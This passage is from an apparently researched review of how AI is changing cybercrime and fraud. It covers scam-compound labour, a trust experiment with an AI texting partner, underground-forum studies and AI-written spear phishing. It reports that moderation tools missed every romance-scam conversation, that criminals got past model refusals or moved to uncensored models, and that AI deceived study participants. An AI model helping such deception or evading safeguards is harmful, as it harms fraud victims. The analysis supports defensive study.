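Early evidence fits this fairly well. *Frontier AI's Impact on the Cybersecurity Landscape* (Guo, Potter and colleagues, 2025) found that criminals were already using AI on a large scale to deceive people, through phishing and faked voices or videos, while most AI attacks on software had appeared only in research. But not all deception is mass crime, since a faked video call may target one company's finance director. The review also predates models that can find serious software flaws cheaply, and it shows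 where criminals adopted AI rather than where losses rose.

The main objection is that mass crime has little labour left to automate, except in the conversations that follow a reply. Hughes and colleagues describe two possible outcomes. In "Vibercrime", chatbots help people write code but leave the criminal economy much as it was. In the "Stand-Alone Complex", someone packages an entire criminal operation so that one person can run it for passive income. In the second case, mass crime would be the first kind of crime in which AI replaces human workers, as well as the first to adopt AI. Even then, many people running the same package would compete for the same victims, and profits per attempt would fall.

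### Targeted crime first

Targeted attacks use the most expensive labour. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* cites research in which turning a software flaw into a working attack took about three weeks on average, and researchers' skills went out of date in about three years. The ransomware group Conti advertised jobs that required considerable training. If a shortage of skilled people limits the number of attacks, AI that could do their work would be worth a lot.

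Valuable targets can leave room for error, depending on where the error happens. Suppose a specialist costs $50 an hour and needs 120 hours to build an attack, for a total of $6,000. An AI attempt costs $20, plus $5 for an automatic test on the attacker's own copy of the software. By Demirer and colleagues' formula, the AI is cheaper if more than one attempt in 240 succeeds. By contrast, one extra failure in 500 was too many for the scammer's final request. Both tasks need expensive workers, but a failed attempt at the attack costs $25 and nobody else notices it, because it happens on the attacker's own computer.

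Errors matter much more once the attacker is inside a company's network, where one mistake can alert the defenders, so people may need to stay involved at that point. Li and colleagues find that pushing AI from good to near-perfect accuracy costs disproportionately more, so it is often cheapest for AI to do part of a task and a person to finish it. A ransomware group might keep all its experts and use AI to attack more companies. Targeted crime would then be an early source of added harm, even though AI would replace few criminals.

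### The middle first

Some crimes take too much work to commit in bulk and pay too little to interest an expert. They fall between bulk spam and attacks on rich companies. Examples include tailored extortion of a ten-person firm, or a scam that takes weeks of conversation with someone who has a few thousand dollars in savings. Criminals have left much of this money alone, and its owners have had little reason to protect it.

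*Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* makes this argument about companies with weak security. It cites a UK government survey in which only 32% of businesses had a policy of installing security updates within two weeks and 40% used two-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity besides a password. These companies may have judged correctly that nobody would bother to attack them, but cheaper attacks would make that judgement wrong before the companies could improve their defences. Little-used software, which Carlini and colleagues expect AI to make profitable to attack, is in a similar position.

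Crimes in the middle bring in too little to pay for much human labour. If a successful attempt brings in $5 on average, a single step that needs a $20 worker makes it unprofitable, so AI has to complete the entire sequence. Suppose the sequence has ten steps and a full attempt costs $1.50. If AI succeeds at each step 80% of the time, only 11% of attempts reach the end, and each completed one costs about $14. At 95% per step, 60% reach the end and the cost drops to $2.50, half of what a success brings in. Because a moderate improvement in reliability can make this kind of crime profitable, it could stay rare for years and then grow quickly. Moving the stolen money might still cost too much per victim.

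This is the best of the three arguments for expecting added harm, because it concerns crimes that would not otherwise happen. It is less useful for predicting who loses a job, since few people were doing this work.

### What would count as evidence

The three predictions can all be partly right. For example, mass crime could lead in AI adoption while the middle leads in added harm. The observations below are about added harm and replacement, because a rise in AI use would fit all three predictions.

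| Prediction | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Mass crime first | Total losses from bulk fraud rise faster than losses from other crimes; groups handle the same number of replies with fewer staff | Messages multiply but total losses stay flat; AI only takes over from older scripts |
| Targeted crime first | Groups that used to attack weak companies start breaking into well-defended ones; ransomware groups hire fewer specialists without attacking less | Losses at large, well-defended companies stay flat while smaller victims lose more |
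| The middle first | Small firms and people with modest savings start to face tailored attacks; the number of victims rises while the typical loss in such attacks falls | Small victims still receive only generic attacks; criminals attack little-used software no more often than before |

Some of these signs are easier to measure than others. In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Barrett, Murray and colleagues calculated volume uplift directly, as the change in the number of attacks. Their models generally showed an increase, though not for espionage by the most capable attackers. They found no simple equation for target uplift, the sign that matters most for the targeted-crime prediction. We can't tell from an increase in attacks whether it comes from mass crime or the middle unless someone also records the effort behind each attack and how much the victim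 had to lose.

Timing can also mislead. A police raid on a scam compound could reduce hiring just as a new AI model comes out, and a new reporting rule could make ransomware appear to spread. Comparing similar crimes over the same period would help. If AI is responsible for an increase in fraud by conversation, the increase should be larger in languages that few scammers could previously write or speak than in English, where human labour was already plentiful. Frauds that require someone to visit the victim's home should change much less.

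## Is AI replacing the workers in scam compounds?

Romance-baiting is a good place to look for evidence that AI is replacing criminal workers, because most of the labour is conversation. But many of the people who type the messages are captives, who may cost their bosses less than software.

The most detailed study is *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues, 2025), which is based on interviews with 145 insiders from scam compounds in Southeast Asia between 2022 and 2025. Of the insiders, 115 were low-level scammers, mostly survivors of trafficking. The other 30 had senior or specialist roles, and included team leaders, compound managers, smugglers, money launderers and AI specialists. The researchers found interviewees through charities, survivor networks and their own contacts, and took notes instead of recordings to keep the interviewees safe.

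### Who does what in a compound

Gressel and colleagues divide the scam into three stages, which they call hook, line and sinker. In the hook, workers message large numbers of strangers, often pretending to have the wrong number. They find out each person's job, age, family situation and experience with investing, and drop anyone who has little money, seldom replies or keeps raising doubts. In the line, the worker poses as someone attractive and well off and sends friendly messages every day for weeks or months. Once the victim trusts this person, senior staff take over for the sinker. They show the victim false profits on a fake investment site, often allow a small withdrawal, and press for larger and larger deposits.

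Workers in the first two stages follow scripts. One Malaysian survivor described copying and pasting prepared dialogue after long training in how to manipulate people. Scripts and training let a compound put inexperienced people to work quickly. They also make those people easy to replace with AI or other captives.

The researchers worked out who did which job in one division of about 300 people in Myanmar, using floor plans that survivors had sketched and staffing data that personnel staff had confirmed. About 87% of the division (261 people) worked on the hook and the line. The other 13% (39 people) handled the sinker, management, money laundering and technical systems. These headcounts come from a single division, and a compound that specialises in fake gambling sites or in impersonating the police may divide its staff quite differently.

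### What the workers use AI for

In late 2024 the researchers added questions about AI to their interviews. All 34 insiders they interviewed after that reported daily use of ChatGPT in their operations. At least three-quarters described using AI to polish the tone of messages, translate them and draft replies from the chat history, so the researchers class these uses as routine. They also class face-swapping for short video calls as routine. Fewer than 35% described AI-written opening messages, shared collections of prompts, or trials in which one worker used AI to answer several victims at once.

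For routine text work, a person still pastes the victim's words into ChatGPT and copies the answer back. Gressel and colleagues saw growing automation of the hook and the early part of the line, but no interviewee described AI running the whole line stage or the whole scam. Their method would have had trouble finding such a case, because most interviewees had escaped from compounds full of workers, and a gang that had already replaced its workers would have few escapees to interview.

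According to the insiders, the main obstacle was cost, because trafficked labour was still cheaper than access to AI models. That agrees with the earlier calculation, in which each reply cost 5 cents from a captive and 21 cents from an AI. However, the paper reports the insiders' claim in one sentence, without figures. Captives who answer messages may know little about the operation's costs, although the managers and AI specialists in the sample might know more. The comparison also dates from 2024 and 2025, and the researchers expected falling AI prices to reverse it.

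Cheaper AI may not be enough to replace the captives, because AI also makes each of them more productive. Suppose a captive costs the boss $20 a day and can keep up 25 conversations unaided, or 80 cents per conversation. If AI drafts the replies and the same captive can manage 100 conversations, the labor cost drops to 20 cents each. Removing the captive would then save the boss 20 cents per conversation instead of 80, so a fully automated system would find it much harder to undercut a captive who already uses AI.

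Safeer Mohammed Koorimannil, an Indian man whom traffickers took to a compound in Myanmar, told the Associated Press (2026), in *US tech powers global scam industry*, that he typically chatted with more than 100 people a shift while posing as a young Singaporean woman. His software used AI models from American companies. According to records he smuggled out, he targeted some 50,000 people in a month, or almost 1,700 a day, so most of them can't have received much more than an opening message. His supervisors gave him four days to make each victim fall in love, compared with the weeks or months that Gressel's interviewees described.

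### A week of texting with an AI

Low costs are a reason to keep using human workers only while AI is no better at the job. Gressel and colleagues tested part of this in an experiment.

The researchers recruited volunteers from a university community and its wider networks, and told them the study was about how people form relationships online. Each participant texted two partners for seven days, spending at least 15 minutes a day with each. The participants did not know that one partner was a person and the other was an AI system. Both partners followed a week-long plan modelled on scammers' playbooks, but kept the conversations platonic. An ethics board approved the deception, and the researchers explained it to everyone at the end.

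The 22 people who finished trusted the AI more. The difference in overall trust scores had a p-value of 0.007, so a gap at least that large would appear less than 1% of the time if people trusted both partners equally. The AI did best on emotional trust and the feeling of connection. It also scored higher on reliability and on a scale of trust in online settings, but those differences were small enough to be due to chance. Participants sent 70% to 80% of their messages to the AI, and several praised it as a good listener.

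On the last day, each partner asked the participant to install a harmless app. The AI persuaded 46% of participants (ten people) and the human 18% (four). The paper calls this difference significant but reports no test of it. Every participant had both partners, so the result of a test depends on how many people installed both apps. McNemar's exact test, a standard test for paired answers, gives a p-value of about 0.03 if all four people who installed the human's app also installed the AI's. If none of them did, the p-value is about 0.18, and the gap could easily be due to chance. Some of the gap may also come from the apps themselves, because the AI recommended a productivity tool and the human a puzzle game.

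The human partners were university staff who had six hours of training and took part as part of their job. Gressel and colleagues note that real scammers have months of practice and face punishment if they fail, so they may well be more persuasive. But a captive with a hundred conversations open can't give anyone much attention, and attention seems to be a large part of what participants liked about the AI. The experiment also didn't test a person using ChatGPT, which is how compounds already work. If a person with ChatGPT builds as much trust as the AI alone, better conversation gives compounds no reason to replace the worker.

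The participants differed from typical victims in ways that could make the study either understate or overstate the real danger. The researchers argue that people at a university probably know more about online deception than most, so the real danger would be greater. But the partners introduced themselves as part of the study team, which gave participants a good reason to trust them and to think an app they recommended was safe. A stranger who texts the wrong number doesn't have that advantage. The 15-minute minimum also kept people talking who might otherwise have stopped replying on the first day. Ten of the 32 people who started the main study dropped out, mostly for lack of time or interest, and those who stayed may have been the ones who enjoyed chatting.

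The participants risked no money, and installing a free app is a much smaller step than sending someone your savings. After the researchers revealed that one partner was an AI, 20 of the 22 participants correctly identified it. The researchers attributed this to hindsight, but guessing would have produced about 11 correct answers, so the AI must have left some recognisable signs. Someone warned in the middle of a scam might notice them too.

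The AI ran on Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o, which are much weaker than today's best models, but it kept up a believable friendship for a week and did at least as well as a briefly trained person. This is good evidence that AI can do much of the work in the line stage, though weaker evidence that it beats an experienced scammer.

Content filters would probably not stop an AI from doing this work. The researchers generated 250 romance-baiting conversations covering the hook and the line, and ran them through three moderation tools from major technology companies. The tools detected none of the scams, and the few messages they flagged were innocent. One of the tools, Meta's Llama Guard 3, caught 97.6% of invented tax scams, which contain threats and demands for money. Friendly messages contain little that a filter could recognise or that would make a model refuse to write them.

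### How many workers would be left?

The figures from the Myanmar division put a limit on what automating the conversations could achieve. Suppose AI removes 90% of the labour in the hook and line jobs and none of the labour in the others. Then

labour left = (87% × 10%) + 13% = about 22%

The division could handle as many victims as before with 22% of the labour, so output per worker can rise to at most 1 / 0.217, or about 4.6 times its previous level. The table gives the same calculation for other levels of automation. Its last column shows how much the number of victims would have to grow before the division again needed all 261 hook and line workers.

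| Hook and line labour that AI removes | Total labour left | Highest output per worker | Hook and line workers needed for the same output | Growth that would occupy all 261 again |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 78% | 1.3 times | 196 | 1.3 times |
| 50% | 57% | 1.8 times | 131 | 2 times |
| 90% | 22% | 4.6 times | 26 | 10 times |
| 100% | 13% | 7.7 times | 0 | None |

At 90%, the division could keep its output steady with about 65 people, of whom 39 would be senior staff. If it kept 300 people and expanded output as far as possible, to 4.6 times the current level, it would need about 180 senior staff and 120 people in the hook and line jobs. Finding another 141 people whom a boss trusts to close deals and handle money would be difficult, so the division would probably expand much less than that.

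The limit depends on senior work growing in step with the number of victims. Some of that work, such as keeping local officials friendly, may hardly grow, which would raise the limit. If people have to check the AI's messages or the gang runs short of promising targets, the real gain will be smaller. The calculation also counts victims rather than money, and an AI that picked out richer people could increase the takings with the same number of workers.

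Nearly complete automation would reduce the need for captives far more than partial automation would. If AI halves the labour in each conversation, a boss who doubles the number of victims still needs every captive. If AI removes 90% of the labour, the number of victims would have to grow tenfold to keep every captive busy. The copying and pasting that insiders described in 2024 and 2025 is much closer to the first case, so it gave bosses little reason to stop recruiting.

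### Recruitment in 2026

In February 2026, Neal Jetton, who runs Interpol's cybercrime directorate, said he had seen no reduction in the trafficking of people into Southeast Asian scam centres. But he forecast that the number of "worker bees" would fall over time, because moving people across borders and bribing officials takes a lot of effort, and a gang could bring in fewer people and use AI to get more out of them (The Star, *AI helps scam centres evade crackdown in Asia, dupe more victims*, 2026). Jetton expects gangs to still need recruiters, coordinators, money handlers and a few engineers.

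UN figures also show no sign of a decline, although they're too imprecise to rule out a small one. *A Wicked Problem* (UN human rights office, OHCHR, 2026) cites estimates of at least 300,000 scam workers from 66 countries, with tens of thousands of people in some compounds. In July, the head of the UN's migration agency told reporters that victims now came from over 80 countries and that the agency was seeing many more cases (*Criminal gangs increasingly lure victims to work in online scam centers*, Associated Press, 2026).

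The rise from 66 countries to 80 doesn't necessarily mean trafficking has spread. The two agencies may count differently, and UN Geneva (2026) notes that the lower figure goes only to March 2025. A growing caseload can also mean more people are getting out, for instance after raids. The migration agency helped about 3,500 victims between 2022 and 2025, a little over 1% of the estimated workforce, and such a small group may not resemble the people still inside.

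Who gangs recruit may be another clue. *Deceptive by Design* (2026), a report by C4ADS, a US non-profit that studies illicit networks, examined AI software that scammers used in Myanmar and the Philippines. One program translated between more than 100 languages, and C4ADS concluded that compounds can now recruit workers whatever languages they speak. If that were the main effect of AI, the share of recruits with good English should be falling. Yet the migration agency says that many victims speak English very well and have degrees. Gangs may want educated people for the parts of a conversation that AI handles badly, or fake adverts for office jobs abroad may attract educated applicants.

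AI can also make captives easier to recruit and control. Stephanie Baroud, an analyst at Interpol, told the interviewers who spoke to Jetton that job adverts for scam centres used to contain obvious mistakes, but anyone can now generate a realistic one in seconds. C4ADS found that one company sold software that recorded employees' working hours, took random screenshots of their desktops and used AI to write reports on their behaviour. Another program let supervisors translate any worker's chats into Chinese. C4ADS worked largely from the companies' marketing and code, which are better evidence of what the software offered than of how much compounds relied on it.

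OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (July 2026) describes another case that combined AI with apparently forced labour. OpenAI traced a group of linked ChatGPT accounts with high confidence to Cambodia, and probably to the area around Poipet, a city known for scam compounds. The users wrote and translated messages to victims. They also made adverts for "chatter" jobs with free flights and meals, kept records of workers' debts and fines, and discussed what appeared to be detention and escape attempts. OpenAI could not confirm the circumstances of any individual worker. However, the gang was advertising for human chatters even though it had ready access to a chatbot.

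### What happens after a raid

Gressel and colleagues expect police pressure to speed up automation, because after a raid a boss has to pay for new premises and workers and could spend the money on AI instead. AI needs no dormitories, and a gang that uses it can spread out its operations, leaving less for the police to find.

After crackdowns, gangs so far seem to have rebuilt with people rather than AI. In February 2025, about 7,000 victims left compounds along the Thailand-Myanmar border in just over two weeks. OHCHR reports observers' complaints that scam centres soon reopen or move after such operations, and that new recruits quickly replace those who leave. Myanmar's military government reportedly shut down a large compound called KK Park in October 2025. *Amid Crackdown, Few Signs of a Slowdown in Scam Compounds* (Scherling, 2026) reports that a KK Park worker said the company had already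 rented another building nearby and planned to move its staff.

The Associated Press found from satellite images that gangs had built at least 25 new compounds in Myanmar since that autumn's crackdown. Scammers at 13 or more of them were online between March and May 2026. A gang that had AI handle its conversations would hardly need a new compound, so this construction is the best evidence that AI had not replaced many workers by the middle of 2026. It isn't conclusive, because satellite images don't show how many people work in a building, and the new sites may hold fewer workers than the old ones.

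Even if scam sites became smaller, it would be hard to tell whether AI was the reason. *Scam Centres* (2026), by the Global Initiative Against Transnational Organized Crime (GI-TOC), a research organisation, suggests that police attention may push gangs from large compounds into small, linked groups in flats and houses. From outside, a gang that split up to hide from the police would look much like one that had replaced most of its staff with AI. An empty building is just as hard to interpret. Marketplace's *Behind the scenes of an abandoned cyber-scam compound* (2026) describes a deserted site in Cambodia, a country where fraud operations remain active.

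Staffing records would be better evidence than buildings of whether AI is replacing workers. If investigators seized one gang's chat logs and staff lists from before and after a move, they could compare conversations per worker. GI-TOC also recommends watching legal call centres, which do similar work openly. AI is already changing how these centres organise their work, but there are signs that human contact still matters a lot.

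### Would automation free the captives?

Jetton's reasoning leads to a hopeful argument. Gangs traffic people because they need someone to type, so if software can type for less, they have no reason to pay recruiters, guards and corrupt officials. Hundreds of thousands of people could eventually escape this slavery, even if the fraud continued.

Automation would mainly benefit people whom traffickers had not yet caught. A boss who no longer needs a captive doesn't have to let that person go. OHCHR describes gangs buying and selling workers, both between compounds and within them, so a boss could sell surplus workers to a gang that had automated less. Baroud doubts that automation would end trafficking, because the networks that supply the compounds could move people for other purposes (Ang, 2025, *AI may replace people in Southeast Asia’s scam complexes*).

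Ang also reports that Ling Li, a scam-compound researcher and one of Gressel's co-authors, worries that governments and charities might lose interest if gangs stopped trafficking foreigners. The gangs could then carry on defrauding people under less pressure. Foreign governments have often pressed Cambodia, Myanmar and Thailand to act after one of their own citizens was seriously harmed. In 2025, for example, criminals kidnapped a Chinese actor in Thailand, and a Korean tourist was found murdered near a Cambodian compound.

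Some countries would probably reduce their pressure more than others. Ethiopia and Kenya, where many of the captives come from, might have less reason to get involved. Countries whose citizens lose money would still have a strong reason. The UN Office on Drugs and Crime puts losses in the Asia-Pacific region at $88 billion or more in 2025, NDTV reports. The US task force on scam centres lists the loss of victims' life savings among its reasons for acting, and Britain, Australia and Singapore have introduced rules that require companies to do more to prevent scams.

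Li's other concern, that police would find it harder to get information from insiders, is more difficult to answer. Koorimannil smuggled out the records of his 50,000 targets, and survivors sketched the floor plans of the Myanmar division. Investigators of an automated gang could ask AI companies for account records, but far fewer witnesses would have seen the operation from inside.

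## What has AI changed for small-time cybercriminals?

Many people who try to make money from crime online work alone or in loose groups, outside scam compounds. They swap tools, advice and complaints on internet forums, so their posts show what they have tried with AI and how it went. Hughes and colleagues released the most thorough study of these discussions in March 2026 and later extended it to 10 July. They found plenty of interest in AI, but little sign that it had made small-time criminals richer or more capable.

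### Reading the forums

The Cambridge Cybercrime Centre keeps an archive of more than 100 million posts from underground forums and chat channels, covering over 15 years. Hughes and colleagues searched it for words such as "GPT", "Claude", "model" and "prompt". They kept whole threads (an opening post and its replies) and dropped those that began before November 2022, when ChatGPT came out. That left 97,895 threads, running up to December 2025.

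Many of these threads had little to do with AI, because people use words like "model" in other conversations too. A program sorted the threads into 122 topics, 11 of which concerned AI. The researchers never counted more than 100 threads a month in those 11 topics. The true number is higher, because the program failed to match 43.7% of the threads on six AI boards to a topic. If it missed the same share everywhere, the peak would still be under 200 a month.

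Two researchers then read 3,203 threads. They drew 300 at random and 300 from across the topics, and used a language model to pick out the other 2,603 as discussions of AI coding. The threads the model picked were longer and more detailed, but they were mostly about coding. They would have been misleading on their own, because the researchers found other, far more common uses in the other samples. For the extension into 2026, the researchers read only 575 threads, so their evidence for that period is thinner.

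### A gang in a box, or vibercrime?

Hughes and colleagues compared what they read with their two scenarios. In the Stand-Alone Complex, a whole gang is packaged for one person to run. In the more modest Vibercrime, skilled coders each look after more projects, and beginners flood the market with fragile software they don't understand. The name Vibercrime comes from "vibe coding", which means describing a program in ordinary language and letting AI write it.

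The evidence is much closer to vibercrime. The researchers found no market for AI agents (programs that carry out long tasks with little supervision) to set up servers, manage networks of hijacked computers or cash out stolen money. They also found no serious malicious software for sale with a language model built in. Vibercrime would mean that AI makes it easier for beginners to get started, and the evidence fell short even of that. The closest thing to a gang in a box was the large networks of fake accounts and websites that some forum members run, which they had been automating for years.

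### Spam, bots and fake romance

One common scheme is to build websites, push them up Google's rankings and earn money from ads. From 2024, people who did this complained that their income was falling because web users were asking chatbots instead of searching, and Google had begun putting AI summaries above its results. They responded by using AI to produce far more pages. One forum member suggested turning lists of local doctors into hundreds of pages of text. Others sold AI-written e-books. Such schemes often earned a few hundred dollars a week and still took hours of copying, pasting and editing.

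AI also helped people who run fake social media accounts. Platforms look for accounts that behave too regularly, and AI can vary what a bot writes and make its activity look more human. According to the University of Edinburgh, where one of the researchers works, hiding such patterns was among the most successful uses in the study.

Low-level romance fraud and "eWhoring" were also early uses of AI. In eWhoring, someone sells sexual chat and pictures while posing as the person in them. Both relied on ready-made pictures and scripts long before chatbots. Some forum members now had AI answer many people at once, while others used it to make each conversation more elaborate. One described replying with a cloned voice and, when a customer was suspicious, making a video call with a fake face. But few people earned a steady living this way. When members discussed copying a successful AI-generated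 influencer, one predicted that 4,995 out of 5,000 imitators would fail.

These uses fit the prediction that mass crime would adopt AI first. They are less helpful for predicting whether AI will replace workers, because many of these people had no staff to replace. Organised romance-baiting, which uses trained teams, mostly takes place elsewhere.

### More content, less money

Adopting AI brought so little profit partly because of saturation, the point at which more attempts bring less profit each. In an invented example that ignores the cost of the AI, 100 spammers each run 100 web pages, and the pages share $10,000 a month in advertising money. If AI lets every spammer run 1,000 pages and the total advertising money stays the same, each spammer still earns an average of $100 a month.

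| Who uses AI | Income per page | Monthly income with AI | Monthly income without AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | $1.00 | – | $100 |
| One spammer | $0.92 | $917 | $92 |
| All but one | $0.10 | $101 | $10 |
| Everyone | $0.10 | $100 | – |
| Everyone, after advertising money falls by 30% | $0.07 | $70 | – |

The first spammer to use AI earns much more. The others then have to adopt it or lose nearly all their income, and once they all use it, they earn no more than they did at the start. If advertising money also falls, they earn less despite producing ten times as much. AI can therefore spread quickly through a criminal trade without making the trade more profitable.

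Scammers can also run short of victims. Romance scammers told each other that people had become warier after seeing so much automated content. Some also said they were losing victims to companion chatbots, which offer romantic or sexual conversation without the fraud. Changes unrelated to AI also contributed, such as the growth of OnlyFans, a subscription site where performers sell sexual content directly. A few sellers responded by going upmarket. One forum member advised a seller who worked with a real woman to advertise that she was real and charge more.

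Total harm can rise even when each criminal earns less. Advertisers may lose little more when ten times as many spam pages split the same budget, although search results get worse for everyone. Scammers aren't limited to a fixed budget in the same way. If ten times as many scammers each earn a fifth of what they used to, victims lose twice as much. Criminals' complaints about poor earnings are therefore weak evidence about total losses.

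### Beginners and skilled coders

One forum member spent an hour trying ten scripts for sorting emails, then asked ChatGPT, which produced one that worked first time. Most of the success stories about coding involved ordinary programming like this, often for a day job or a hobby, and usually came from people who already had some skill. They could break a task into steps and see what had gone wrong, whereas beginners got stuck as soon as the code failed. Hughes and colleagues found no credible account of anyone on the forums using AI to discover a new security flaw or meaningfully improve an attack.

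Beginners also still had their ready-made scripts. Many had joined a forum as much for the company as for the knowledge, and a chatbot that teaches hacking doesn't replace the company.

Chatbots sold specifically for crime, such as WormGPT, were disappointing. People asked for free access and speculated about what the tools might do, but most who tried them reported that the tools couldn't produce usable code without expert help. In 2024, the apparent developers of one well-known product admitted that it was just an unrestricted chatbot built on a model that anyone could download.

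Other researchers found much the same. *What hackers talk about when they talk about AI* (Dupont, Whelan and Paquette, 2026) studied 163 forum conversations from the first seven months of 2025. Criminal AI products came up in 50 of them, but only six of the 27 products had more than two mentions, and experienced users dismissed several as scams or repackaged chatbots. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025) narrowed 16,106 listings from three forums to 32 that concerned uncensored models. ReliaQuest, a security company, suggests that sellers concentrate on access to existing models because a good attack tool is expensive to build and still unreliable.

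*Keep going, bro. You’ve got this!* (Biasini, 2026) describes records that the security group Cisco Talos collected from criminals' own computers, showing what they had typed into AI coding tools. Novices made malicious programs that worked but did little, and couldn't improve them. Advanced users built sophisticated tools. This agrees with the forum study that skill matters, but suggests that the most skilled people gain much more than a little saved time. The records show what people did rather than what they said, although criminals careless enough to leave them exposed may not be typical.

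### Coding takes off in 2026

From January 2026, forum members used Anthropic's Claude models for coding on a large scale, as software companies were doing. Most of this coding was the ordinary programming that an illegal business needs. Beginners still complained that they couldn't get anything useful, and more people reported that their AI-written programs had become hard to maintain.

A typical poster announced a finished project, then complained that nobody would pay for it. Prices for software work fell and freelance jobs became scarce. In one discussion of personal finances, people mentioned supplementing their fraud income with low-paid manual work. Hughes and colleagues conclude that AI coding had become the baseline rather than a way to get ahead.

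When saturation forces a coder to halve the price of a phishing website, the fraudster who buys it saves money. The coder may complain on a forum, but the buyer has no reason to post about the saving. Falling prices could therefore mean that AI is helping fraudsters even as it hurts their suppliers.

### What refusals cost

Hughes and colleagues found that refusals by mainstream models made crime more expensive. After late 2024, forum members struggled to get round the refusals, and the methods they found usually stopped working within a week. Many turned to older models that they could run on their own computers, but these were slower and less capable, and they needed costly hardware. In 2023, one group charged $1 each for fake nude pictures of real women, which suggests that most customers couldn't easily make them themselves. The researchers propose tracking such prices to measure how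 well some safeguards work.

Refusals probably affect beginners most. If finding a way round a refusal takes five hours and the method works for a week, someone who wants one script has to spend all five hours on it, while someone who sends 10,000 messages that week spends less than two seconds per message. However, the AI company may notice heavy users and close their accounts. Forums have a busy trade in replacement accounts, which can be cheap. Dupont and colleagues quote a seller who wanted $80 for an account with a subscription that normally cost $250 a month.

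Biasini sees refusals as much less of an obstacle. In the Talos records, most criminals got models to comply without any sophisticated technique. One switched to an uncensored model after a refusal, and another met resistance only after the attack tool was finished. The two findings may differ partly because people who are stuck complain on forums, while those who persist leave long records on their computers. Coding requests are also hard to judge, because legitimate security testers ask for similar things.

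Refusals probably discourage casual users but do much less to stop determined ones. They also do little to prevent the most common uses in the forum study, because blog posts, like friendly messages, look harmless.

### What the forums might miss

A criminal who had found a profitable use for AI might keep quiet about it. Hughes and colleagues reply that guides and services would soon have appeared for sale, as they did with earlier methods. That is reasonable, but a lack of discussion is hard to interpret. Discussion of AI-written articles peaked early and then declined, which the researchers take as a sign that the methods worked and people no longer needed advice. Someone who can do the whole job with an ordinary commercial tool might never need advice. Flashpoint (2026), a security company, argues that criminals now run AI tools on their own machines and so have less need of forums.

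Security companies report far more activity. Flashpoint's *Global Threat Intelligence Report* counted over 22 million posts about AI and crime in the first half of 2026. CSO Online's *AI tools becoming hot commodities on ransomware marketplaces* (2026) reports that another company, Halcyon, saw posts about AI tools rise from 38 in December 2025 to 1,486 in February 2026. Halcyon searched the messaging app Telegram as well as forums and markets, and Hughes and colleagues accept that some communities may have moved to Telegram. But a seller can post the same advert hundreds of times, and a count of adverts doesn't show whether anyone bought the tool or made money with it. Hughes and colleagues also saw more scams in 2026, especially fake offers of access to Claude. Security companies sell protection against these threats, so they have a reason to choose large numbers.

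An independent count on another forum found few mentions of AI. *All the Pieces Matter!* (Sundriyal, Raharja and colleagues, 2026) examined 373,024 posts and comments made up to January 2026 in nine communities on Dread, a dark web forum. Only 0.30% mentioned AI, and 62% of those mentions came from the hacking community. The communities for bank fraud and money laundering had eight mentions between them. The search used product names and particular phrases rather than the word "AI" itself, so it must have missed some discussions. But even in the hacking community, AI appeared in only about 1% of posts and comments, so the paper's description of fraudsters as absorbing AI rapidly seems too strong.

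The study by Hughes and colleagues also leaves out organised groups and forums that admit only selected members. Dupont and colleagues included some of these elite forums and concluded that criminals were still at the "experimental curiosity stage". Participants thought AI was more promising for fraud than for malicious software. But the conversations they studied ended in July 2025, and Sophos has since linked one ransomware operator to AI agents that did weeks of development work in much less time. The most capable groups may therefore already be well ahead of the forums.

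Models also kept improving during and after the study. In September 2026, *Uncensored AI sold on hacking forum* (Markovic, 2026) reported that criminals could subscribe to a service that could write malicious software. A month later, *Stolen AI API keys are paying for hackers' autonomous scans* (Pogorelec, 2026) described an autonomous hacking tool for sale that ran on stolen access to AI services. Neither sale proves that beginners can now carry out attacks they couldn't before. But the study's finding about beginners is the one most likely to go out of date, because beginners got stuck when code failed, and newer AI agents can test and repair their own code.

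### Programmers out of work

Hughes and colleagues suggest that AI's largest effect on cybercrime could come through the legitimate job market. Many forum members have day jobs in computing, and from mid-2025 they grew increasingly worried about losing them. If companies lay off large numbers of programmers, some may turn to fraud or other crime.

This is still speculation, because the forum posts show anxiety about work but don't show that newly unemployed programmers have joined. Crime may not pay them well either, since the price of criminal software is falling too. Palmer (2026), in *Cybercriminals Are Worried About AI Taking Their Jobs Too*, reports that people who write malicious software by hand also fear losing work to AI.

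AI is also creating some criminal jobs. Since January 2026, Sophos has seen more offers to hire or team up with AI specialists, including adverts for people who are good at writing instructions for models. An unemployed programmer could do that work. Even a few such recruits could matter, because skilled people have gained the most from AI so far.

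## How much has AI helped attacks on high-value targets?

The forum studies leave out the people most likely to attack a bank or a large company, because skilled groups rarely discuss their work where researchers can read it. Evidence on these attacks comes from phishing email experiments and a few real cases that companies and police have described. AI did a lot of the work in several of these cases, but the people using it usually already had skills, stolen passwords or an organisation behind them. There is much less evidence of complete beginners breaking into valuable targets.

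### Emails written for one person

Spear phishing means sending an email written for one particular person. It used to be slow because someone had to look the person up first. *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (Heiding, Lermen and colleagues, 2024), the source of the 54% click rate mentioned earlier, tested whether AI could do the whole job. The researchers recruited 101 people through flyers and email lists at universities. Participants expected targeted marketing emails and didn't know that the researchers would send phishing emails or record their clicks.

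The researchers split them at random into four groups of about 25. One group received an ordinary scam email, which the researchers had toned down until spam filters let it through. Another received one written by human experts. For the other two groups, an AI tool searched the web for each person, wrote a profile and wrote an email to match. A researcher could correct the tool's work for only one of these groups.

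The fully automated emails did as well as the experts' email. The tool found accurate and useful information about 88% of people and profiled the wrong person 4% of the time. Each automated email cost about four cents. Researching and writing one by hand took the researchers about 34 minutes. *Evaluating Large Language Models' Ability to Automate Spear Phishing* (Heiding, Lermen and colleagues, 2026) later reported the same click rates in a journal.

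When 54% of a group of only 25 people clicks, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 35% to 71%. The comparison is also a little unfair to the experts, who wrote one invitation to join a research project and sent it to their whole group, while the AI wrote a new email for each person.

In a much larger trial, a human writer had a better chance and outperformed the AI. *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models* (Czybik, Kouam and colleagues, 2026) tested 7,741 employees of a German university as part of its security training. A phishing researcher wrote a separate email to each of 100 people, with five minutes for research and two for writing. The AI wrote to 3,310 others.

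| | Heiding and colleagues | Czybik and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Clicks on an ordinary phishing email | 12% | About 4% |
| Clicks on an email by a human expert | 54% (one email for the whole group) | 24% (one email per person) |
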